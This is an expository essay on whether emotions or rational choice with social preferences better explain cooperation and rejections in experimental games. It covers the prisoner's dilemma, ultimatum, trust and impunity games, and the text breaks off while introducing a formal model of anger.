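# Emotion and rational choice as rival explanations of cooperation in experiments

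## The puzzle of cooperation and the two kinds of explanation

Experimental economists and psychologists study cooperation by having volunteers play short games for real money. Each player's interest conflicts with that of the pair or group, and the games are simple enough that a theorist can work out exactly what someone who cared only about money would do. Decades of these experiments have shown that many people act differently. They cooperate with strangers they will never meet, turn down money when the split looks unfair, keep promises that nobody can enforce, and pay to punish cheats.

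There are two rival kinds of explanation for these results. On a rational choice account, people choose the option that best serves their preferences given their beliefs, and those preferences need not be selfish. On an emotion-based account, an event in the game provokes a feeling that causes the choice, and the person would have chosen differently without that feeling. How far the two accounts conflict depends a good deal on how one states them, so it helps to describe the games first.

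### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada (2020) converted players' points into tickets for a $30 lottery. They used these payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
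| **Defect** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 7 instead of 5. If the partner defects, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. A selfish player therefore defects whatever they expect the partner to do, and two selfish players end up with 3 each when they could have had 5 each. Real players cooperate far more than selfish players would. Cooperation rates averaged 47% across 37 studies, with results ranging from 5% to 97%.

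The size of the payoffs also affects behaviour, though it shouldn't for a selfish player, who earns more by defecting whenever the payoffs are in that order. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants on one-shot games, in which partners don't play each other again. Cooperation rose with the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had pooled 96 studies and put more weight on the risk of cooperating alone. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the one-shot games in her data that meet the strict definition of the dilemma, the effect of this risk was no longer significant. At least some players seem to respond to how much the pair can gain by cooperating.

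The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave four players 20 tokens each and let them decide how many to put into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A token put into the project is worth 1.6 to the group but 0.4 to the person who gave it, so the selfish choice is to give nothing. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while they get 24. In 12 such experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, players began by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens, but by the final period 73% of them gave nothing. An explanation has to account for both the early giving and its decline.

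In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a share of a sum to another, the responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999 by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, summarizes how people play differently in experiments. The vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50% of the sum, and almost none are below 20%. Responders frequently reject low offers, and they reject less often as the offer rises. The pattern holds even when the stakes are rather high.

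In the trust game, one player decides whether to become vulnerable to another. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe a version in which a person receives $5 and may keep it or hand it to a stranger. If it changes hands it grows to $20, and the stranger may return $10 or keep everything. A selfish stranger keeps everything, so a selfish first player never hands over the $5. In two of their studies 64% and 56% handed it over, and 79% and 90% of second players chose to pay back. (This is a much-replicated game: Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the original version, with more than 23,000 participants.)

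The trust figures are odd because the trusting players were so pessimistic. On average, they put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other. They said they would want a 62% and 75% chance of winning, respectively, before betting the same $5 in a lottery. Based on these answers, only 30% of them should have trusted.

### Rational choice in three steps

Many writers use "rational" to mean "selfish". Oliverio (2025), in *Cooperative behavior and affect heuristic*, lists egoism as a postulate of rational choice theory, along with the ideas that people act for the sake of consequences and weigh costs against benefits. Oliverio therefore counts the rejection of an ultimatum offer as a violation of the theory. Dunning and colleagues use "rational" in much the same way. This definition makes the theory too easy to refute. A rejection shows that people do not care only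 about money, but it is consistent with the claim that people choose what they prefer.

The simplest rational choice account still assumes that people are selfish, and explains cooperation by future payoffs. Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma above there is a probability *d* of another round, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns 5/(1 − *d*) points on average. Defecting now earns 7 points and then 3 in every later round, for an average total of 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). A selfish player therefore does at least as well by cooperating when *d* is 0.5 or more, meaning there is at least an even chance of meeting the same partner again. Reputation works in the same way, except that the future partners are other people who have heard how the player behaved.

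The argument breaks down if everybody knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. People still often cooperate in such games, as de Melo and Terada note, and they also cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, where they have no future gains to protect. Concern about how they look to the experimenter doesn't seem to explain this. Dunning and colleagues report that making the trust decision completely private did not reduce trust, although it did make second players less likely to honour it.

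One defence of the selfish account is that people evolved in repeated interactions, where cooperation is rational, and mistakenly carry the behaviour into one-shot games. *The Social Motivation Hypothesis for Prosocial Behavior* (Godman, Nagatsu and Salmela, 2014) lists this among the main approaches. But this is a claim about where the behaviour came from, and it implies that the person in the laboratory is not maximising money.

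The next step drops selfishness and keeps everything else. A social preference is a preference that depends on what other people receive as well as on one's own payoff. Reviewing the evidence from laboratory and field, Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude that a large majority of people have some preference of this kind and that the purely selfish are a minority. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known version, inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs that is stronger when one is the person behind. For two players *i* and *j* with payoffs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the utility of player *i* is

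*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Alpha measures the dislike of being behind and beta the dislike of being ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time. Beta is at least 0, less than 1, and never larger than alpha. A player who is ahead and has a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a beta of 1, the same player would throw a dollar away to narrow the gap. Fehr and Schmidt exclude this case because they think it very implausible. Alpha has no upper limit. A player who is behind and has an alpha of 4 will give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

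In the prisoner's dilemma, if a player expects the partner to cooperate, the formula gives cooperating a utility of 5, since both players get 5. Defecting gives the player 7 and the partner 2, for a utility of 7 − 5β, so cooperating is at least as good when beta is at least 0.4. If the player expects the partner to defect, cooperating gives the player 2 and the partner 7, for a utility of 2 − 5α. Defecting gives both players 3, for a utility of 3, and is always better because alpha can't be negative. A player with a beta of at least 0.4 therefore does best by matching the move they expect from the partner.

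Between two such players, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If alpha and beta are both 0.6, for example, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is at least 80% likely to cooperate. A similar process can explain the collapse of contributions in the public goods game. Fehr and Schmidt show that under certain conditions a single selfish player can bring everyone else's contribution down to zero, even when the others care a lot about equity. Fehr and Schmidt stress that they still assume players are rational.

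Inequity aversion depends only on final payoffs, so it has trouble explaining why people behave differently in games with the same payoffs. Dunning and colleagues gave students two such games. Each player got $5 if the first player declined to take a chance on the second, and $10 if the second player repaid that chance. If the second player took advantage, the second got $15 and the first got nothing. The players moved in turn in the trust version and simultaneously in the other, which resembled a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers note that it isn't strictly one, because the first player doesn't earn more by defecting against a cooperator. Across two studies, 63% and 56% of the students took the chance in the trust version, but only 31% and 36% did so when the moves were simultaneous. Many looked puzzled when told that the two situations were largely equivalent. The students expected somewhat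 better treatment in the trust version, but those expectations explained only part of the difference, and a utility function defined over payoffs alone cannot explain the rest.

The last step lets preferences depend on beliefs. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), the economist Rabin modelled people who return kindness with kindness and harm with harm, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. To tell help from harm, they have to judge the other person's intentions, which depend on what that person thought would happen. In the trust game, a second player who keeps the whole $20 leaves the partner with the same amount of money whether the partner expected $10 or nothing, but keeping it feels worse if the partner expected $10. A preference whose strength varies with what someone expected is called belief-dependent. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in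 Leader-Follower* models frustration as depending on how the outcome compares with the payoff a person initially expected. Economists now have formal theories of both anger and guilt based on such preferences.

Preferences that depend on beliefs can also account for social norms. Godman and colleagues describe the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. This fits the trust results fairly well, since the students' excess trust tracked their sense that they ought to trust. But models with belief-dependent preferences are difficult to use. Rabin's model covers only two-person games in which the players choose at the same time, and its mathematics is much harder to apply than that of ordinary game theory. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their formula for that reason,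 though they granted that intentions matter.

### Feelings that cost money

An emotion-based account begins with what happens to the player. According to de Melo and Terada, emotion theorists broadly agree that emotions arise from appraisal, a conscious or unconscious judgement of an event against one's own beliefs and goals. Different appraisals produce different emotions, each with its own bodily changes, expression and tendency towards a kind of action. Anger follows the judgement that someone else has unfairly caused harm, and it motivates retaliation. Guilt follows the judgement that one has caused the harm oneself, and it motivates making amends or avoiding the act in the first place. Gratitude follows the judgement that someone has helped intentionally, and it motivates returning the help.

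On this view, a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 does so because she is angry, not because she has compared the two options and found that zero dollars has the higher utility.

*Multiplicity of emotions*, a paper on the functions of emotion in decision making, separates anticipated emotions, which are beliefs about how one will feel later, from immediate emotions, which a person feels while choosing. An immediate emotion is integral if the decision problem itself causes it, like anger at the offer on the screen. It is incidental if its cause has nothing to do with the decision, like sadness left over from a film shown beforehand. The dispute is about immediate emotions, since a rational choice account can treat anticipated guilt as a bad outcome that a person foresees and avoids.

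In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank gave the most influential explanation of why people have feelings that lose them money. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, emotions act as a commitment device, making people carry out threats and promises that would not benefit them at the moment of acting. Guilt stops someone from cheating, and anger makes someone punish a cheat, even when a cool calculation favours doing otherwise.

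In the trust game, a second player can profit from being known to feel guilt. One known to be selfish never receives the $5 and goes home with nothing, while one known to be too guilt-prone to keep all the money receives it, pays back $10 and goes home with $10. Likewise, a responder with a known temper gets better ultimatum offers than a placid one, so she seldom has to act on the temper. Fehr and Gächter trace the same idea to Frank and to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and illustrate it with the American petrol queues of 1979, when drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed in. Nobody in such a queue expects to meet the same queue-jumper again, so a fight makes no sense as an investment, but a general expectation that people will fight keeps queues in order.

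One weakness of the argument is that it needs the feelings to be visible. Someone who looked honest and felt nothing would do better than either of the second players above, by receiving the $5 and keeping all $20. If such people were common, others would stop trusting those who looked honest. *Emotions as strategic signals* makes the more technical objection that Frank's theory rests on constrained maximization, and that this idea has not survived criticism. Constrained maximization is the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person adopts a policy of cooperating with others who have adopted it. The problem is that once the partner has moved, following the policy is no longer in the player's interest, so a player who is still free to choose will drop it. A feeling solves this problem only if the person can't switch it off at will.

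### Why both accounts can fit the same choices

In Frank's theory, people act from emotion, and they have the emotion because it pays off. Researchers on cooperation distinguish proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism that moves the person now, from ultimate ones, which describe why the disposition evolved or persists (Harrison and El Mouden, 2011, *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour*). For Frank, the proximate cause of a rejection is anger, and the ultimate cause is that angry people got better deals. Explanations based on advantage and on feeling can thus both be true of the same rejection, and many quarrels between the two camps come from people answering different questions.

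Even on the proximate question the accounts are hard to pull apart, because a theorist can write a feeling into a utility function. The economics paper *Tractable Model* offers a very short example:

*u* = *m* + θ*y*

Here *m* is one's own money, *y* is the other player's money, and θ is an emotional state that depends on how the other player has behaved. Resentment makes θ negative and gratitude makes it positive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects cooperation gets 5 + 5θ from cooperating and 7 + 2θ from defecting, and so cooperates if gratitude has raised θ to at least two thirds. A player who expects defection and resents it has a negative θ, and defects. Inequity aversion gave the same pattern, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the player felt grateful or just disliked being ahead.

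Many economists would be untroubled by this, because they think a utility function only has to predict what people choose. On their view, people act "as if" they were weighing their own interests against those of others, whether or not they actually do so in their heads. Rahal and Fiedler (2021), in *Cognitive and Affective Processes of Prosociality*, describe most economic models of prosocial choice in these terms, including the theory of warm glow, in which the pleasant feeling of having done good enters the utility function as one more benefit. They worry that when people have only a few options, quite different processes can produce the same choice.

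The "as if" defence seems reasonable if the aim is only to predict choices in situations much like those already studied. It is weaker when an experimenter changes something the model has no variable for, such as adding a ten-minute wait before the responder answers. It then matters whether anger caused the responder's choices, because anger may fade over ten minutes while a settled dislike of inequality presumably doesn't.

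Godman and colleagues, writing from philosophy and psychology, complain that economic models of prosocial behaviour have been "rather silent" about proximate mechanisms. They say the approach based on repeated games treats motives as irrelevant, while the social preference approach equates them with tastes for certain distributions of money. Bicchieri's account of norms is better informed psychologically, but it still leaves unexplained why other people's expectations matter to anyone. The economist Robert Sugden answers that people are averse to being resented. Godman and colleagues reply that this leaves a similar question open, because a stranger's resentment needn't matter either.

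Their own proposal is that people find contact and affiliation with others rewarding from early in life and act in anticipation of that reward. Part of the evidence comes from studies in which strangers who tapped or walked in time with each other reported feeling more connected, and sometimes cooperated more afterwards, without reporting any shared emotion. A psychological explanation like this one need not be an emotional one. A person who acts for an anticipated reward is still satisfying a preference, and the three accept that most of their argument is broadly consistent with the rational choice tradition. But they object to measuring rewards only in money, and they doubt that a single utility function will ever cover all prosocial behaviour.

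### What would tell them apart

A separating prediction is an outcome that one account predicts and the other rules out or doesn't predict. Which outcomes qualify depends on which accounts are being compared. Cooperation in an anonymous one-shot dilemma is evidence against selfishness, but it doesn't help us choose between inequity aversion and gratitude. When people behave differently under identical payoffs, as in the comparison of the trust game with its simultaneous version, this is evidence against explanations based on preferences over payoffs alone, though a rational choice theorist can still appeal to norms or beliefs.

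To test emotion against a rational choice account that already includes social and belief-dependent preferences, an experimenter has to change the feeling while holding payoffs and beliefs fixed, or the reverse. Integral emotions make this hard because a lower offer angers the responder but also changes her payoff and what she thinks of the proposer. Incidental emotions avoid this problem. A film shown before the game gives the responder no information about the offer, so if an infuriating film makes her reject more often, a fixed utility function over payoffs and beliefs cannot explain it. A defender of rational choice can always answer that the film changed her preferences, but if preferences shift with every film, they can't be used to predict her behavior until someone has measured her mood.

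Emotion-based accounts can also be hard to refute, since almost any choice can be credited to some feeling after the fact. Such an account is testable only if it specifies the event, the feeling and the choice in advance, and predicts that the choice will change when the feeling is absent. Finding that angry responders reject more offers isn't enough, because the judgement that an offer is unfair could cause both the anger and the rejection, with the anger contributing nothing. Ruling that out requires estimating a path-specific effect, the part of the offer's influence on rejection that operates only through anger.

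## Why people reject low offers

Responders in the ultimatum game reject an offer of about 20% of the money roughly half the time, a figure that Xiao and Houser's *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* draws from decades of experiments. Proposers seem to expect these rejections. Cooper and Kagel's *Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) reports that when Forsythe and colleagues compared two games in 1994, the most common offer fell from half the money in the ultimatum game to nothing in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say.

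Whatever makes people reject low offers, they do so less often when they would lose more money. In the Slovak Republic, Slonim and Roth varied the sum to be split from the local equivalent of $30 to three months' average wages, and the rejection rate for all offers below an even split fell from 26% to 14%. Andersen and colleagues used a top sum a thousand times the smallest, with instructions that encouraged proposers to offer little. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20%, and responders rejected only one offer out of 24.

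### The threshold that inequity aversion implies

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives an exact rule for when to refuse. Call the whole sum 1 and the responder's share *s*, where *s* is less than half. If she accepts, the proposer has 1 − *s*, which puts her behind by 1 − 2*s*, so her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both players have nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when

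*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with an alpha of 0.5 rejects any offer below 25% of the sum, and one with an alpha of 1 rejects any offer below a third. Even a responder with an alpha of 4 accepts 45%, because the threshold approaches half the sum as alpha rises but never reaches it. A responder rejects an offer of 20% only if her alpha is above one third. If half of responders reject such an offer, then about half must dislike being behind enough to have an alpha above one third.

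The formula sets the threshold as a proportion, so a responder who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of three months' wages. The Slovak results contradict that. Cooper and Kagel point out that Rabin's model and Bolton and Ockenfels's 2000 model of inequality predict that rejections will largely disappear when the sum is big enough. Fehr and Schmidt's model could predict this too if the dislike of inequality grew more slowly than the money, so the Slovak results show a fault in the formula's shape and are only weak evidence against rational choice.

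Economists have also derived rejection thresholds from spite and anger. In the model in *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a responder sets a positive threshold if and only if she has some degree of spite. Asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way raises the threshold, but only in people who already have social preferences. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* builds anger into the preferences themselves. Players get angry at anyone who turns out to be less than minimally altruistic, and the model fits the ultimatum and dictator results with parameter values that Rotemberg finds more plausible than those Fehr and Schmidt need.

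### Anger at an insult

On the emotion-based account the responder takes a low offer as an insult. The psychologists Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan argued for this in 1996, partly from what responders reported about their own feelings. The reasoning, as *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* sets it out, is that a proposer would make a low offer only to someone they thought would put up with it. The responder resents this and refuses. (That paper itself prefers an explanation based on how far an offer falls from what the responder had expected.)

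Self-reports of anger are weak evidence that anger causes people to reject offers, because judging an offer unfair could cause both the anger and the rejection. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024) had a similar problem in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. They gave 143 adults 30 offers, each with a short message, and the messages became more offensive ("come on, loser!!!") as the offers became less fair. Rejections were associated with anger but not with irritability, and it's hard to tell whether the angry participants were rejecting the low offers or the insults.

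Brain imaging seemed to offer evidence about emotion that didn't rely on self-report. In 2003 Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders and found that activity in the anterior insula, a region other researchers had linked to disgust and anger, correlated with how often they rejected unfair offers. But the insula is also active when people feel physical pain or watch someone else in pain. Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, add that the scans couldn't be used to tell whether the activity reflected an emotional response to unfair treatment or the pursuit of a fair outcome. An inequity-averse responder presumably finds inequality unpleasant, and that reaction must also involve brain activity.

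### Dice, delays and notes

Experimenters have made more progress by changing the game so that the two accounts predict different results. If a computer draws the offer at random, an inequity-averse responder should still reject the same offers, because the payoffs are the same. The emotion-based account predicts fewer rejections, because responders have nobody to blame and so less reason to be angry.

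Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers from an ordinary proposer, a computer and a third party with no stake in the split. She asked people in advance for the lowest offer they would accept. They would take significantly less from the computer than from either human source, and their minimums for the two human sources didn't differ significantly.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, raise two problems with Blount's study. Unlike people who faced the computer, people who faced an ordinary proposer had to decide in both roles before they learned which one they would play, so they had to consider the proposer's position. Blount also led some participants to believe in proposers who did not exist. The procedure evidently mattered, because when Blount told people beforehand that they would be responders, the share willing to accept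 $1 or less from a human proposer rose from under 35% to over 60%. Even then, people accepted lower offers from the computer.

Falk and his co-authors ran a cleaner test with a different game. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 away. B can then reward A or pay to punish A, and each point spent on punishment takes three from A. In one condition A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter went to each B and rolled two ten-sided dice to choose it, with odds that matched the moves human players had made in an earlier experiment. B's responses were much weaker with the dice, and 30% of the Bs neither rewarded nor punished, whereas no B was purely selfish when A chose.

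*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) also showed that responders reject identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Rabin's kind of preference can produce this pattern because it depends on intentions, and so can anger, but a preference defined only over final payoffs can't. These experiments therefore count against inequity aversion as a complete explanation, but they don't help settle the larger dispute about emotion.

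Blount's third-party offers are harder for a theory of reciprocity to explain. A responder who rejects one takes money from the other player, who did nothing wrong, and costs the third party nothing. A responder who wanted to punish the person responsible would have no reason to do this. Anger taken out on whoever the responder can hurt would explain the rejections, but so would simple inequity aversion, which has trouble explaining only the responses to the computer's offers.

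A delay before answering is a better test of emotion, because it changes neither the payoffs nor the proposer's intentions. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, divided 168 students at Maastricht University evenly between two versions of a €10 ultimatum game. Everyone filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Responders in one version answered the offer and then did the questionnaire, while those in the other saw the offer, did the questionnaire, and then answered.

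| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

Waiting before answering made no significant difference to responses to higher offers. Its effect on low offers was large enough that, given how responders behaved, a proposer would have earned the most by offering €5 to someone answering at once and €1 to someone answering after the wait.

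A fixed alpha can't explain this, but anger that fades would. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) reports that Sutter and colleagues found more rejections of low offers under time pressure, which fading anger would also explain. But the ten minutes also gave responders time to think, and they may have decided that €2 is better than nothing without ever having been angry. The topics of their questionnaires, which ranged from favourite colours to social justice, made no significant difference to acceptance. The experiment was also fairly small. Each version had 42 responders and only some of the offers were low, so each of the percentages above is based on a handful of people.

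The effect of a cooling-off period is also less robust than it looks. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz had responders wait 24 hours in a large internet experiment. The wait did not reduce rejections when people played for cash. It did when they played for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, where they also rejected fewer unfair offers to begin with. If anger caused the cash rejections, it could last a day, which makes it look much like a settled preference.

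Xiao and Houser gave some responders a way to express emotion other than rejecting the offer. Pairs divided $20, once and anonymously. In 62 pairs the responder could only accept or reject. In the other 86 the responder could also send the proposer a note with the decision, free of charge, and about 87% did. Ten raters who knew neither the offer nor the decision judged the emotion in each note. They found that 15 of the 19 responders offered 20% or less had written something negative.

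Without notes, 12 of 20 responders rejected offers of 20% or less. With notes, 6 of 19 did. Some notes show how close the decision was. One responder who took the $4 wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Another took it but wrote that they would rather get nothing.

The difference in rejection rates (60% without notes, 32% with them) is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiao and Houser used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and got a *p*-value of 0.04. The more common two-tailed test would double that to about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. For offers of exactly 20%, 7 of 14 responders rejected without notes and 3 of 15 with them. If two more of the 19 responders in the version with notes had rejected, the overall rates would have been 60% and 42%.

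If the effect is real, inequity aversion can't account for it, since sending a note doesn't change how much money anyone gets. Xiao and Houser think people reject partly to express how they feel, so they have less need to reject when they can do this in a note for free. They also mention a rival explanation, that the note is itself a punishment because being called greedy is unpleasant. The result would then fit ordinary economics, because people who want to hurt the proposer would reject less often when they had a free way to do it. A third possibility they raise is that the note lets a responder take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position. An experimenter could separate the first two explanations with a note that no proposer ever sees, since that would let responders vent without hurting anyone.

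### Rejections that punish nobody

The impunity game is an ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects loses her share but the proposer keeps theirs. Suppose the proposer offers $2 of $10. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind. Accepting leaves her $6 behind and is worth 2 − 6α, while rejecting leaves her $8 behind and is worth −8α. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, which is positive for every α the formula allows, so the more she dislikes being behind, the stronger her reason to accept. A responder who wants to punish unkindness would also accept, because the proposer keeps $8 either way.

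So neither standard social preference can explain a rejection here. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) found that 30–40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was about the same in a private version, where the proposer never learned what the responder did. A wish to punish the proposer or send them a message therefore can't explain these rejections.

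Yamagishi and colleagues explain the result with Frank's idea of emotion as a commitment device, in which anger or moral disgust makes people ignore the immediate consequences of refusing. Takagishi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Yamagishi's, then had 15 students play the impunity game in a scanner. The students rejected about 45% of unfair offers, and their right anterior insula was active when they rejected but not when they accepted. This may mean that the insula activity in Sanfey's ultimatum game was emotional too, since rejecting an offer in the impunity game cannot produce a fair outcome. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the insula responds to many things.

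A rational choice theorist can still reply that some people prefer not to take part in an unfair deal. That may well be true, but if the theory allows this preference, no rejection in any version of the game could count against it.

A more specific objection is that responders in Yamagishi's experiments may have worried about how they looked, because they handed their decisions to an experimenter or entered them on a computer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, tried to remove this worry. Each of 427 students in Hefei, China, took an envelope from a box and carried it into a cubicle. The envelope held an offer, usually 2 yuan out of 10, and the money itself. The student pocketed the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Half of the set-ups had an experimenter in the cubicle,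 and the rules also varied in whether the proposer would learn of the decision.

When the student was alone and the proposer would not find out, 31.3% rejected the 8–2 split. In the other three set-ups, between 52.6% and 59.2% did. Ma and colleagues conclude that negative emotion is enough to make some people refuse, and that concern for reputation leads more people to do so. The conclusion about reputation seems sound, since an audience of any kind raised the rejection rate by more than 20 percentage points.

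I find the first harder to accept on this evidence.

The students also marked on a sheet, with no money at stake, whether they would accept each of nine possible splits. In the fully private set-up, 35.9% rejected an offer of 2 yuan out of 10, but 7.6% rejected 5 yuan and 26.1% rejected 9 yuan. Anger at a low offer cannot explain why students refused 9 yuan. Some may have felt awkward about taking so much or misread the sheet, and the same could be true of some who privately rejected 2 yuan. No real proposers took part, and the experimenters did not ask anyone how they felt, to protect anonymity, so there is no direct evidence that the students who refused were angry.

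### Angrier, and more likely to accept

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used real proposers, who offer less when they can't lose anything, so responders in the impunity game come to expect bad offers and may stop minding them. To avoid this problem, the researchers told only the responders whether a round was an ultimatum or an impunity game. Each of 156 students at Utrecht played 48 rounds, changing partners every round. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80/20 split in their own favour. They learned nothing about rejections until the end, and then only their total points, so responders couldn't build a reputation or teach proposers to offer more.

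Responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet after the last round, they reported having felt angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game. The anger was mild in both games, with the highest average at 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

In each session, four responders wore sensors on the scalp and face. Unfair offers made them frown very slightly more, but frowning did not predict rejection. Responders whose resting brain activity suggested a proneness to anger did not reject more offers either. Among responders whom a separate test had classed as prosocial, a brain signal about a quarter of a second after the offer appeared did predict rejection. The researchers take this signal to mark a violated expectation. Prosocial responders also rejected 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, while individualistic responders rejected 27%. Yamagishi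 and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, had found no relation between being prosocial and rejecting unfair offers.

Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse low offers because of social preferences, probably a preference for returning unkindness more than a dislike of inequality. They acknowledge several limits. Each responder saw only about 20 unfair offers, which made the brain measurements less precise. Only the difference between the games comes from an experimental manipulation, so the links between anger, frowning, brain signals and rejection are correlations. People also rated their anger after 48 rounds, when they may have been making sense of what they had already done. Among individualistic responders, reported anger was associated with rejection, but the researchers suspect that the rejections came first and the reports of anger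 followed.

The brain signal is weaker evidence for social preferences than claimed. Noticing that an offer is worse than expected is also the first step towards getting angry about it, so the signal could just as well be part of an emotional response.

### Reading the impunity results together

The experiments disagree a lot about how often people refuse money when the refusal punishes nobody.

| Experiment | Who set the offers | Rejections, impunity game | Rejections, ultimatum game |
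|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | mostly the experimenters | 30–40% | 60–70% |
| Takagishi and colleagues | the experimenters | about 45% | not played |
| Ma and colleagues, fully private | the experimenters | 31.3% | not played |
| Buskens and colleagues | real proposers | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Yamagishi's group had blamed earlier low rates on wording, because one of the experiments that found hardly any rejections had not used the words "accept" and "reject". The Utrecht experiment used them and still got 6.5%, so wording can't fully explain the low rates. The use of real proposers may also matter, as may playing both games in turn, which would make it obvious to responders that refusing achieves nothing in one of them. The Utrecht students also rejected unusually few 80/20 offers in the ordinary game. A cultural difference is possible too, because the other three experiments took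 place in Japan and China and none of these studies used the same procedure in two countries.

Even so, in every study that included both games, people rejected less often in the impunity game. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports this pattern for every offer of 30% or less, even though participants rated the offers in the impunity game as less fair. This is evidence against the idea that anger makes people disregard consequences altogether, because the two rejection rates should then be similar. The rates differed even in Yamagishi's own data.

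If the impunity rate measures the ordinary rejections that don't depend on consequences, these make up about half of all rejections in Yamagishi's experiments and about a fifth in Utrecht. Both figures are too high for inequity aversion or reciprocity, which predict zero, although a few percent could easily be mistakes. The Utrecht result alone is only weak evidence against rational choice theory. The fully private refusals in Hefei are harder to dismiss, even allowing for the people who also turned down generous offers.

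The remaining rejections, between half and four fifths of the total, happen only when refusing hurts the proposer. Buskens and his co-authors credit these to social preferences, but emotion could explain them too. Emotion theorists usually describe anger as motivating retaliation, and refusing in the impunity game can't hurt the proposer. An angry responder would therefore take the $2 and stay angry, as the Utrecht students did. Their result rules out blind anger, but it doesn't show whether people who refused in the ultimatum game acted on anger at the proposer or on a cool preference for paying back unkindness, because either motive would lead them to accept when refusing has no effect on the proposer.

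Researchers have tried to distinguish the two explanations through experiments on mood, and through one that separates the judgement that an offer is unfair from the anger it causes. Among the variants discussed here, only delaying the response comes close to distinguishing them, and the results conflict. A ten-minute delay led most students in Maastricht to accept €1, while a full day's delay made no difference to people playing for cash over the internet.

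## Testing a formal theory of anger in a simplified ultimatum game

To tell an angry responder from one who calmly prefers to retaliate against unkindness, an experimenter needs a definition of anger precise enough to predict something that the calm preference doesn't. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019) offer one in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*. They keep the assumption that people maximise utility but include anger in the utility function. In their theory, people become frustrated when they can no longer get as much money as they expected, and then want to reduce the earnings of whoever they blame.

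### How the theory works

A player's frustration is the payoff they expected at the start of the game minus the best payoff they can still get, or zero if they have lost nothing. In the simplest version, a player with one opponent values each option at

*u* = *m* − *k* · *F* · *y*

Here *m* is the player's own money, *y* is the opponent's money, *F* is frustration, and *k* is the player's sensitivity to anger, which is never negative. Without frustration, the last term disappears and the player takes whichever option pays them most.

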